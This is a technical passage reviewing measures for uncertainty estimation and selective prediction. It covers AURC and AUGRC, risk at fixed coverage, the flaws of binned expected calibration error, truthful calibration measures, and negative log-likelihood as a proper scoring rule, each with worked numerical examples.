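Galil and colleagues use two imaginary stock-market models to illustrate how much accuracy affects AURC. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but it gives every correct prediction a confidence of 0.6 and every wrong one 0.4. An investor who acts only on B's 0.6 predictions never acts on a wrong one. Yet A has the better AURC, at 0.05 against about 0.23 for B (lower is better). Whether that is a flaw in AURC depends on the investor, since someone who needs a prediction for every stock should choose A.

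### How much a confident error weighs

An error that enters early stays in the accepted set at every higher coverage, and at first there are few other answers to dilute it. An error in position k adds this much to the AURC:

w_k = (1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n)

With ten answers, the weight is 0.293 in position 1, 0.110 in position 4 and 0.010 in position 10. Answer 4 alone therefore accounts for more than half of the AURC of 0.189.

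*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) derives the weight each error gets in the limit of infinite data. Scaled to average 1, the weight is −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of answers with equal or lower confidence. An error at the median confidence gets a weight of 0.69, one at the 99th percentile gets 4.6, and the weight has no upper limit.

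### Traub and colleagues' objections

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this weighting is excessive. They distinguish between evaluating a system at a chosen threshold, for which they accept selective risk, and comparing methods across all thresholds. For the second purpose they set out five requirements:

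- **Task alignment:** the measure responds to both the classifier's accuracy and the score's ranking quality.
- **Monotonicity:** improving either of these while the other stays fixed improves the measure.
- **Ranking interpretability:** ranking quality reflects how far the order is from the best one, as it does when AUROC counts pairs.
- **Score flexibility:** the measure works with any confidence score, including one from outside the classifier.
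- **Error flexibility:** the measure works with other kinds of error than right or wrong, such as the quality of an image segmentation.

By their assessment, AURC fails on monotonicity and ranking interpretability. AUROC fails on task alignment because it ignores accuracy, and on error flexibility because it needs a right-or-wrong label. NLL fails on score flexibility because it needs the classifier's probabilities.

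They demonstrate the monotonicity problem with three invented scores on 20 predictions. We can also demonstrate it with the ten answers by moving the four errors to different positions.

| Ordering | Positions of the errors | AUROC | AURC | Risk at 40% coverage | Risk at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 7, 9, 10 | 0.833 | 0.189 | 25% | 25% |
| One early error | 3, 8, 9, 10 | 0.833 | 0.208 | 25% | 25% |
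| No early errors | 5, 7, 8, 9 | 0.792 | 0.187 | 0% | 37.5% |

The ordering with no early errors has the worst AUROC and the best AURC. For Traub and colleagues, this shows that AURC is broken.

The argument relies on treating AUROC as the definition of ranking quality, though. AURC is monotonic in a weaker sense, because it improves whenever a wrong answer swaps places with a more uncertain right one. The size of the improvement depends on where the swap happens. Swapping positions 1 and 2 changes the AURC by 1/n, and swapping positions 100 and 101 changes it by a hundredth of that, while both swaps change AUROC by the same amount. Someone who plans to accept only the most certain 40% of answers would have good reason to prefer the ordering with the better AURC.

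### AUGRC

Traub and colleagues instead count accepted errors as a share of all answers, not just accepted ones. They call this the generalized risk, and the area under its curve the AUGRC. The generalized risk equals selective risk times coverage, so a single early error can no longer produce a spike. For the ten answers, it is 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Joining these points with straight lines, starting from zero at zero coverage, gives an area of 0.12.

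AUGRC has a simple relationship to AUROC and accuracy (acc):

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2

To see why, draw two answers at random and use the first one's uncertainty as the cut-off, so that the system accepts every answer less uncertain than the first. Coverage is then equally likely to take any value, and AUGRC is the probability that the second answer is both wrong and accepted (with ties counting half). This can happen in two ways.

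1. Both answers are wrong, which has probability (1 − acc)². By symmetry, the second is the less uncertain one half the time. This contributes (1 − acc)²/2.
2. The first is right and the second is wrong, which has probability acc × (1 − acc). The system accepts the wrong one if it has lower uncertainty than the right one, which has probability 1 − AUROC.

For the ten answers, the formula gives 0.167 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4²/2 = 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, which matches the area. The 0.08 is unavoidable with four errors in ten, and the 0.04 comes from the four misordered pairs, at 0.01 each. (Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the chance that two random predictions are both wrong, or that one is wrong and more confident than the other, right one. That chance is actually twice the AUGRC.)

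The integration method matters on small test sets. Averaging the ten values would give 0.14. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, points out that averaging adds the error rate divided by 2n, which can change which of two models ranks higher when their accuracies differ.

The formula also implies that AUGRC ranks several scores on one model's fixed answers exactly as AUROC does, because accuracy is the same for all of them. Reporting both in this situation adds no evidence about the ranking. When we compare different models, differences in accuracy can outweigh differences in AUROC. A model with 90% accuracy and a random score has an AUGRC of 0.050, which is lower, and therefore better, than the 0.056 of a model with 70% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.95. AUGRC also ranks Galil and colleagues' model B below model A, at 0.18 against 0.025. Accuracy and AUROC, reported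 separately, contain all the information in AUGRC, at least when answers are simply right or wrong.

Comparing scores by AUGRC can also require a lot of labelling. If two classifiers agree on a case, its label can't affect which is more accurate, but it can affect which has the better AUGRC, because they may rank the case differently. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, Kuboyama found that labelling only the cases where classifiers disagreed was always enough to identify the most accurate one, but never enough to identify the one with the best AUGRC. Identifying the best AUGRC required labels for at least 56% to 57% of the cases on average.

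### Does the choice change the results?

Traub and colleagues compared AURC and AUGRC on six image datasets, using 13 confidence scores. The top three scores differed between the two measures on five of the six datasets. The researchers averaged each score's rank over 500 bootstrap samples, and significance tests indicated that the rankings were stable under each measure, so the differences probably aren't due to chance in the test data. The comparison can't show which measure is right.

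A few very confident errors can cause this disagreement. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, a classifier trained with DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and better ranking than a rival that used Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many randomly altered passes through a network. The rival still scored better on AURC because of such errors, which were mostly on ambiguous or mislabelled images. Switching from AURC to AUGRC moved the DeepGamblers score from eighth place to third.

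The DeepGamblers classifier made 446 errors on 10,000 test images. If the score ranked all of them last, the AURC would be 0.00101, the best achievable value. A single error ranked first adds about 0.00098, so one mislabelled photograph can nearly double the best achievable AURC. The same error adds 0.0001 to the AUGRC, about a tenth of its best achievable value.

### Do confident errors deserve extra weight?

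Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, chose excess AURC over AUGRC. They study software that decides whether Android apps are malicious and refers doubtful cases to analysts. A confident error never reaches an analyst, so they want a measure that emphasizes such errors. The choice mattered little on their data, where the two measures ranked the methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. A correlation that high still allows changes among the top few methods, so this result doesn't contradict Traub and colleagues.

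The argument is weaker for their own application than it appears. Their simulated system aims to refer 400 apps a month, on average 11.7% of those that arrive, so it runs at about 88% coverage. At that coverage, an error ranked first and an error in the middle of the ranking are both accepted and do the same damage, but AURC gives the top-ranked error far more weight.

Extra weight on the most confident answers makes more sense for a system that will release only those answers, such as a diagnostic tool that answers one case in ten. It also makes sense if people check confident answers less carefully. But it requires reliable labels at the top of the ranking, where a single marking mistake affects the score most.

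Researchers haven't settled on one measure. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) still calls AURC a popular summary. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both AURC and AUGRC, and *A Canary in the Neural Mine* adds AUGRC as a secondary measure because abstaining on easy cases can't inflate the score.

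### Risk at a fixed coverage

Both areas average over coverages that a particular user may never choose. If a clinic can review 20% of its scans, it needs to know the risk at 80% coverage. Of the three orderings in the table, the one with the best AURC has the highest risk at 80% coverage, 37.5% against 25%. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports the same problem in an experiment where Monte Carlo dropout had a favourable area and did well at 50% to 70% coverage, but was inferior at 80%.

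Galil and colleagues compare two classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, but it couldn't reach 95% selective accuracy at any coverage. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%, so a user who requires 95% could use only that model. Galil and colleagues therefore recommend measuring coverage at the required accuracy, or risk at the required coverage, when an application has such a requirement.

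Fixing the coverage also prevents misleading comparisons between systems that abstain at different rates. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested ways of getting language models to withhold doubtful answers to factual questions. GPT-5 mini was wrong on 53% of its answers when it answered nearly everything. Telling it to say "I don't know" when uncertain cut this to 22%, but it then answered only 29% of the questions. Ranking its answers by stated confidence and keeping the top 56% gave an error rate of 32%. We can't tell from the 22% and 32% error rates which method picks out errors better, because a system can usually lower its error rate just by answering less. The paper's own method, a prompt that announces rewards for right answers and for abstaining, had an error rate of 36% at the same 56% coverage, so the confidence ranking was slightly better for this model.

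A result at a single coverage reflects nothing about the ranking except which side of the cut-off each answer falls on, and an author who picks the coverage after seeing the curve can pick a flattering one. Coverage may also drift after deployment, because a threshold that withheld 20% of cases one month may withhold 30% the next. *ShiftGuard* reports AURC together with the selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage, which is a reasonable compromise. If only a certain range of coverages is plausible, Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC restricted to that range.

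None of these measures, in their usual form, accounts for some errors being worse than others. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a mistake in a practice algebra problem with a wrong medication dose. AURC and AUGRC can replace the right-or-wrong label with a graded loss, which Lei and colleagues consider a partial solution. *UtilityBench* also gives each of its 15,000 questions its own penalty, based on language models' judgements of which failures would do the most harm. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L and an unnecessary refusal loses C, the best policy is to answer when the probability of being right is at least (L − C)/(1 + L). When refusals carry no penalty, this threshold is 50% for L = 1 and 90% for L = 9. Applying the rule requires calibrated confidence, because an ordering of answers doesn't give the probability that each is right.

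## What does expected calibration error measure, and how can an uninformative score pass it?

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from being calibrated, which a threshold rule needs. It does not measure how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### From perfect calibration to a number

A model's confidence is perfectly calibrated if, for every value c that it reports,

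P(r = 1 | c) = c

Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that a single answer can't match its confidence unless that confidence is 0 or 1, so calibration is a property of groups of answers. The population ECE is the average departure from the ideal over all the predictions the model might make:

ECE = E[ |P(r = 1 | c) − c| ]

A test set rarely contains many answers with exactly the same confidence, so researchers usually estimate ECE in bins:

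1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into B bins, often 10 to 20 of equal width.
2. Put each answer into the bin that contains its confidence.
3. In each bin, compute the average confidence and the share of answers that are right.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two, and average these gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers.

In symbols, with n_b of the n answers in bin b,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

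Suppose the system that gave the ten answers reports a confidence of 0.9 for the five answers with low uncertainty scores and 0.3 for the other five.

| Answers | Confidence | Share right | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. The system is overconfident about the first group and underconfident about the second, but ECE doesn't show this because it uses the absolute value of each gap. A reliability diagram shows the direction of each error by plotting accuracy against confidence for each bin.

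Computing ECE involves subtracting confidence from the share of right answers, which makes sense only if the confidence is between 0 and 1 and meant as a probability. The raw uncertainty scores of the ten answers therefore have no ECE until a recalibration map converts them to probabilities, and the ECE then depends on both the score and the map.

For classifiers, ECE normally uses only the probability of the predicted class. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) object in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that a doctor may also care about the probability of the second or third most likely disease. Class-wise calibration covers those probabilities too, but it goes beyond the question of whether the chosen answer is right.

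### What a low ECE is good for

Calibration lets people act on a confidence without knowing anything else about the model. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) illustrates this with a rain forecast. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one has a loss of 0.9. It is then best to carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated, no other rule based on that forecast alone does better than applying this threshold to it, even if a better forecaster exists.

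A small ECE gives an approximate version of this guarantee. If a decision's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, treating the confidence as the true probability lowers the average payoff by at most 2 × ECE compared with the best rule based on the same confidence. With an ECE of 0.03, the reduction is at most 0.06. Gopalan and Hu state this bound for the population ECE, so a low binned estimate doesn't guarantee it.

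ECE is also easy to interpret. A value of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average, whereas an NLL of 0.45 means little without a comparison.

### A constant can score perfectly

Now suppose the system reports a confidence of 0.6 for all ten answers. Six are right, so the ECE is 0. But the AUROC is 0.5, as it is for any constant score, and the confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to check.

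This score can be produced from the overall accuracy alone, without any knowledge of the individual questions. If someone estimates an accuracy of about 0.7 from 1,000 labelled answers and reports that number as the confidence for each of 1,000 new answers, the expected ECE is about 0.016. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), a constant-confidence baseline for language models has an ECE of 0.01. *JUCAL* (2026) similarly notes that a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies can reach an ECE of zero.

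If a model is usually right, a constant confidence score can give a low ECE without exactly matching the model's accuracy. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence gives deceptively low values in this case. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.98 has an ECE of 0.03. If it still reported 0.98 on harder questions, where it is right 60% of the time, its ECE would be 0.38, so the low value reflected easy questions.

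Scores can be equally well calibrated but differ in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Reporting 0.8 for the first five answers and 0.4 for the last five also gives an ECE of 0, with an AUROC of 0.708. Replacing both values with 0.6 keeps the ECE at 0 but removes the information about which answers are more likely to be right. That information can improve decisions. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and withholding an answer scores 0, so the system should answer whenever its confidence exceeds 0.5. With the constant score, it answers every question and gets 6 − 4 = 2 points. With the two-level score, it answers only the first five and gets 4 − 1 = 3.

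Merging can also improve ECE. The original confidences of 0.9 and 0.3 had an ECE of 0.1, and replacing both with their average, 0.6, lowers it to 0. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that this replacement never increases ECE, whatever the confidences and outcomes, because pooling lets overconfidence and underconfidence offset each other before the absolute value is taken. They prove the same for the other calibration measures that existed at the time.

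A team could end up with a near-constant confidence without trying to cheat. If a raw score is unrelated to correctness, a recalibration map fitted to enough data will turn every value into roughly the overall accuracy. The ECE will fall sharply, and a reader who sees only the ECE before and after recalibration will think the uncertainty estimates have improved. Reporting the ECE of a constant confidence next to the model's own would expose this.

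### Opposite errors cancel

Binning can also produce a low ECE. Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.35 and half have 0.65, but the model is right 50% of the time in both groups. Each confidence is off by 0.15, so the population ECE is 0.15. With three equal bins, both groups fall into the middle one, which runs from 0.33 to 0.67. The average confidence and the accuracy in that bin are both 0.5, so the binned ECE is 0. With ten equal bins, the groups fall into separate bins and the binned ECE is 0.15.

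Without sampling noise, binning can lower the ECE but cannot raise it. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, construct a case where the true accuracy alternates between 0.2 above and 0.2 below the confidence, 25 times over the range. The average squared gap is 0.04, but binning into any ten intervals would give at most 0.016. Real models probably don't alternate like this, but the binned result alone can't rule out milder versions. Nixon and colleagues note that an apparent improvement in ECE may come from more gaps cancelling within bins instead of better confidences.

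Errors can also cancel between classes. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning on an ImageNet classifier. This method replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on validation data. It cut ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, apparently removing most of the miscalibration, but a version of ECE computed separately for each class and then averaged fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. Histogram binning adjusts almost exactly what ECE measures, so ECE overstates how much the method improves calibration.

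Using more bins doesn't help when errors in opposite directions share the same confidence, because they still cancel within a bin. Suppose a diagnostic model reports 0.8 for every patient in two equally large groups and is right for 70% of one group and 90% of the other. It is perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence is too high for the first group and too low for the second. Gopalan and Hu describe a stricter requirement, multicalibration, under which a model must be calibrated within many groups of inputs. A constant confidence fails this requirement if accuracy differs between the chosen groups. However, checking multicalibration requires information about the inputs, while ECE needs only confidences and correctness labels.

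### The choice of bins

The 0.35/0.65 example has two different ECEs depending on the number of bins, and the same happens with real models. Nixon and colleagues ranked recalibration methods by their calibration error with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. With equal-width bins, the average rank correlation between these rankings was only 0.37, where 1 would mean that the number of bins didn't affect the ranking.

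Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, saved versions of a small image classifier throughout training and measured each on 5,000 test images from CIFAR-100. Going from 5 to 2,000 bins reversed the relationship between ECE and classification error, so the number of bins determined whether the more accurate versions looked better or worse calibrated. However, 2,000 bins is extreme for 5,000 images.

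Where the bin boundaries fall also matters, especially for language models, which tend to state their confidence in round numbers. With ten equal bins, 0.9 lies on a boundary, so it may be pooled with either 0.85 or 0.95, depending on which bin the code puts it in. When a model uses only a couple of dozen distinct values, as the ones tested by Dai and Wang did, giving each common value its own bin is better because it avoids this problem.

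### Small samples inflate ECE

Suppose 300 answers are split evenly into 15 bins, and in every bin both the confidence and the true accuracy are about 0.7. Calibration is perfect, but each bin has only 20 answers, so its observed accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) = 0.10. The average absolute gap between confidence and observed accuracy is then about 0.08. The expected ECE is also about 0.08, because ECE averages absolute gaps, so chance errors in different bins don't cancel.

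More generally, if n predictions fill B bins equally and the accuracy is p in each, perfect calibration gives an expected ECE of about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)B/n). The table compares the expected ECE for 15 bins with that for a constant confidence, which always occupies a single bin.

| Answers | Expected ECE, 15 bins | Expected ECE, constant 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.082 | 0.021 |
| 3,000 | 0.026 | 0.007 |
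| 30,000 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

All the values in the table come from chance. An ECE of 0.08 on 300 answers is therefore no evidence of miscalibration, and a constant score has an unfair advantage over one that uses the whole range.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) shows that the size of this overestimate may differ between models, so it can also distort comparisons on the same test set. Chatterjee and Barber prove that the bias for the squared version of ECE is at most B/n and can be of that order.

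Sampling noise raises the estimated calibration error, while cancellation within bins lowers it. More bins reduce cancellation but increase noise. Chatterjee and Barber cite a proposal to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the sample size. With a proportionality constant of 1, that gives about 7 bins for 300 answers and 22 for 10,000.

No choice works for every model, though. Chatterjee and Barber adapt a theorem that applies whenever a model's confidences fill some interval, however narrow. If the interval is centred on 0.5, every estimator of the squared ECE is off by at least 0.125 on average for some distribution of data, regardless of sample size. When confidences never repeat exactly, an estimator has to rely on outcomes at nearby confidences, and in the worst case the model's accuracy there is quite different.

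### A tiny change can move ECE by half

Even with unlimited data, a tiny change in confidence can change ECE a lot. If one right and one wrong answer both have a confidence of 0.5, the ECE is 0 and the AUROC is 0.5. If the right answer's confidence rises to 0.501 and the wrong one's falls to 0.499, the accuracy is 1 at the first confidence and 0 at the second, so the ECE jumps to 0.499 and the AUROC to 1.

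*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of example to show that ECE is discontinuous. Binning doesn't fix the problem. An even number of equal-width bins puts a boundary at 0.5 and gives an ECE of almost 0.5, while an odd number puts both answers in the middle bin and gives 0.

Torabian and Urner (2024), in *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability*, use nearly the same pair of predictors to show that calibration and accuracy are independent. They also prove that a predictor equals the true probability everywhere if and only if it is calibrated and strictly monotonic, which means that it ranks the inputs exactly as the true probability does. Ranking the inputs correctly by their recorded outcomes is not enough to meet the second condition.

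Researchers dispute how often such jumps happen in practice. Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024) prove in *How Flawed Is ECE?* that when there are finitely many possible inputs, ECE can jump only at predictors that give several inputs exactly the same confidence. They also build a continuous version of ECE by adding random noise to the model's outputs before converting them to probabilities. Its values were nearly identical to those of binned ECE across various models on standard image datasets, including ImageNet. They conclude that the theoretical problem may not matter much in practice.

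That is reassuring for image classifiers, which rarely give two answers the same confidence. It is less reassuring for language models that give 95% on nearly half of their answers, because these ties make a jump possible. However, the size of the jump depends on the confidence. If a calibrated group of answers at confidence c splits perfectly into right and wrong ones, its ECE goes from 0 to 2c(1 − c), which is 0.5 at c = 0.5 but only 0.095 at c = 0.95.

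### What better estimators can fix

Cancellation within bins, dependence on the choice of bins and inflation in small samples are faults of the binned estimate, not of the population ECE. But the population ECE is still 0 for a constant confidence equal to the accuracy, and it can jump when confidences change slightly. A better estimate can't fix these two problems.

Lane's review counts 82 major calibration metrics, many of them attempts to repair ECE. The main approaches fix different problems.

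| Repair | What it does | What it fixes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-mass bins | Puts the same number of answers into every bin | Nearly empty bins, some of the sensitivity to bin choice | Cancellation, inflation |
| Debiasing | Subtracts the gap expected from chance | Most of the inflation | Cancellation, bin choice |
| Smoothing | Replaces bins with a weighted average over nearby confidences | Bin choice, jumps | Some cancellation between nearby values |
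| Distance to calibration | Measures how far confidences must move to become calibrated | Jumps | Harder to estimate from confidences and labels alone |
| Ranking approach (rankECE) | Compares neighbouring answers in order of confidence | Bin choice, inflation, most cancellation | Jumps |

All five still accept a constant equal to the accuracy, because it is calibrated.

Modern networks give most predictions a confidence near 1, so one or two equal-width bins often determine the result. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions. In Nixon and colleagues' comparison, they raised the rank correlation between results computed with different numbers of bins from 0.37 to 0.59, which is still far from stable. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) also found equal-mass bins consistently less biased than equal-width bins, on data simulated to resemble the output of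 real image classifiers.

To reduce bias in the binned estimate, Kumar and colleagues estimate how large the gaps between confidence and accuracy would be by chance and subtract this from the result. The correction helps most when there are many bins or few samples. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* proposes an alternative that increases the number of equal-mass bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. Its average absolute bias was about 31% lower than the debiased estimator's.

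Smooth ECE replaces the bins with kernel regression, a moving average that gives more weight to closer confidences, and sets the window's width from the data. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) considers smooth ECE more precise than binned ECE but subject to the same major drawbacks. The paper therefore proposes a measure based on expected utility that rewards informativeness as well as calibration.

ECE is the largest value that the average of w(c)(r − c) can reach when w is any function of the confidence c with values between −1 and 1. The smooth calibration error, an older measure, is defined the same way, except that w can't change faster than c does. It therefore can't switch from −1 to 1 between 0.499 and 0.501, and the pair of answers that had an ECE of 0.499 has a smooth calibration error of about 0.0005.

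Błasiok and colleagues define the **distance to calibration** as how far a model's confidences would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. For the same pair, this distance is 0.001, because moving both confidences back to 0.5 is enough. This matches the intuition that the two versions of the score are almost the same. But the distance depends on the inputs, so confidences and labels alone don't determine it, even to within a constant factor.

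Błasiok and colleagues recommend two approximations that are easy to compute, the interval and the Laplace kernel calibration errors. Anyone who has to use bins should shift all the boundaries by a random amount and add the average bin width to the result, which gives an upper bound on the distance from calibration. With 15 bins, this adds 0.067, so the bound isn't informative for a well-calibrated model.

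**The ranking approach.** Chatterjee and Barber sort the answers by confidence and multiply the errors of each neighbouring pair:

rankECE = (1/n) × Σ (r_i − c_i)(r_{i+1} − c_{i+1})

If two neighbouring answers have nearly the same confidence, and accuracy at that confidence level differs from it by g, then each answer's error averages g. The product of the two errors averages about g². Chance errors in the two answers are independent, so they cancel on average, whereas binned ECE turns them into positive gaps. The result estimates the *squared* ECE, so a uniform gap of 0.1 gives 0.01.

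On average, rankECE never exceeds the squared ECE, and it is close to it unless accuracy fluctuates very rapidly as confidence changes. In simulations and with four pretrained sentiment classifiers on Amazon and Yelp reviews, rankECE came closer to the reference value than binned estimates using several different numbers of bins. The reference for the reviews was a debiased binned estimate on 50,000 cases, so that comparison isn't fully independent of binning. The basic formula assumes that no two confidences are equal, and ties need an extended version.

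Even with a better estimator, detecting miscalibration takes a lot of data. Chatterjee and Barber derive a test for perfect calibration from rankECE. For 300 answers with confidences near 0.7, the test rejects calibration at the 5% level when rankECE exceeds about 0.020, which corresponds to a typical gap of 0.14. With 10,000 answers, that gap falls to about 0.06. A model can therefore be off by several percentage points and still pass on a fairly large test set.

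### Measures that reward honest confidence

In the table of chance values above, a constant gets a lower expected ECE than a perfectly calibrated score spread over 15 bins, so a forecaster who wants a low ECE has a reason to hide what they know. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) calls a calibration measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the best expected result by reporting them.

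Hartline and colleagues show that ECE can be much better for a constant forecast than for the true probabilities. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and we compute ECE without bins. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities gives a different number each time, so each number is compared with a single outcome, 0 or 1, and differs from it by at least 1/3. Always reporting 0.5 gives an ECE that shrinks towards 0 as the sample grows. On a large sample, even a slightly wrong constant, such as 0.51, gets a lower ECE than the true probabilities.

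Their solution, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), splits the confidences at a boundary q. It adds up the errors c − r in each of the two bins, squares both totals, and divides their sum by n². ATB is the average of this over all values of q from 0 to 1. Ordinary squared binned ECE also divides each bin's squared total by the size of the bin, so a forecaster can gain by moving answers into one large bin. ATB leaves out this division, and its expected value then splits into two parts:

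E[ATB] = (ATB computed against the true probabilities) + (1/n²) × Σ p_i(1 − p_i)

The second part is the same whatever the forecaster reports. The first is zero for honest reports, so honesty can't lose.

But ATB barely penalizes a constant forecast. Suppose half of the answers have a 0.8 probability of being right and half have 0.4. On a random sample of n answers, reporting these probabilities gives an expected ATB of 0.20/n, and reporting 0.6 for every answer gives 0.24/n. With 1,000 answers, the values are 0.00020 and 0.00024, and the difference is much smaller than the random variation in either. Both values approach zero as the sample grows, as they should for a measure of calibration, because both forecasts are calibrated.

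Lu and colleagues extend the method to several classes and to any number of bins chosen without looking at the outcomes. If every answer has its own bin, their basic measure is the average squared error divided by n. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes, and it rewards informative confidences. This helps explain why their truthful measures ranked the CIFAR-100 classifiers in nearly the same order when the number of bins changed. Their guarantee about rankings applies only to models already close to calibrated, and they warn that language models may not meet this condition after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

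Lu and colleagues had to add a small penalty for wrong answers when scoring a classifier's confidence in its chosen label. Without the penalty, a classifier could sometimes improve its score by choosing a less likely label whose correctness was easier to predict.

Truthfulness is harder to achieve when forecasters see each outcome before making the next forecast. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example with three blocks of equal length. Suppose rain has a 50% chance on each of the first 100 days, the next 100 days are certain to be dry, and the last 100 are certain to be wet. If it rains on 56 of the first 100 days, an honest forecaster who reports 0.5, then 0, then 1 has an ECE of 0.02. A strategic forecaster keeps reporting 0.5 for the first 12 dry days before switching to 0. Rain then follows 56 of 112 forecasts of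 0.5, and the ECE is 0, although the forecaster knew that those 12 days would be dry.

Gokul and colleagues prove that in this setting no measure can be perfectly truthful and still separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts on large samples. They also construct measures under which the relative amount a forecaster can gain by being dishonest shrinks almost exponentially with the number of forecasts, so the impossibility result should matter little in long sequences.

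## What does negative log-likelihood measure?

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of the penalty −ln p over a model's predictions, where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. The penalty is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. It is harder to get a good NLL than a good ECE with an uninformative score. For example, a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy has an ECE of 0, but its NLL is well above 0 unless the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

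### Two measures with one name

"What actually happened" can mean two things. Label NLL uses the probability that the model gave to the true answer, out of all the possible answers. Correctness NLL uses only the confidence c in the chosen answer and the correctness label r:

correctness NLL = −(1/n) × Σ [ r_i ln c_i + (1 − r_i) ln(1 − c_i) ]

Suppose a classifier assigns probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three classes and predicts the first. If the first class is correct, label NLL and correctness NLL are both −ln 0.6 = 0.51. If the second is correct, label NLL is −ln 0.3 = 1.20 and correctness NLL is −ln 0.4 = 0.92. If the third is correct, label NLL is −ln 0.1 = 2.30, but correctness NLL is still 0.92 because it doesn't depend on how the model divided the remaining 0.4 between the other two classes.

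Mucsányi and colleagues prove that correctness NLL never exceeds label NLL when the confidence is the largest class probability. With two classes, the two are identical. They are quite different as training objectives, though. When Mucsányi and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10, it reached about 67% accuracy with label NLL and 54% with correctness NLL, but its ECE was very slightly better with correctness NLL.

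Papers often don't distinguish the two versions by name. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) computes log-likelihood and the Brier score (average squared error) from all the class probabilities. *CALIBER* (2026), which studies the confidence that language models state, computes the Brier score from confidence and correctness alone. Negative log-likelihood can also mean the value a language model assigns to its own answer, which is an uncertainty score rather than a measure of such a score's quality.

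Correctness NLL is the natural counterpart of AUROC and ECE, since it also needs only a confidence and a correctness label.

### Why honesty is the best policy

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports a confidence of c. The expected charge is

L(c) = −p ln c − (1 − p) ln(1 − c)

The derivative of the expected NLL with respect to c, −p/c + (1 − p)/(1 − c), is zero only when c = p. The second derivative, p/c² + (1 − p)/(1 − c)², is always positive, so c = p is the minimum. Forecasters who want the lowest expected NLL should therefore report the probability they believe, which makes the log score a proper scoring rule. It is *strictly* proper because no other report does equally well.

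The Brier score, (c − r)² averaged over the answers, is also strictly proper. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) works out both scores for an event with a true probability of 0.7.

| Reported probability | Expected log loss | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.25 |

Both scores are lowest for the honest report. Squared error penalizes 0.5 and 0.9 equally because both are off by 0.2, while log loss penalizes the overconfident 0.9 almost twice as much as the cautious 0.5.

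Label NLL is proper even though it uses only the probability reported for the true class. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an example in which three classes have true probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The expected NLL is −(0.8 ln s₁ + 0.2 ln s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the reported probabilities of the first two classes. Only the true probabilities minimize it, because raising one reported probability means lowering another.

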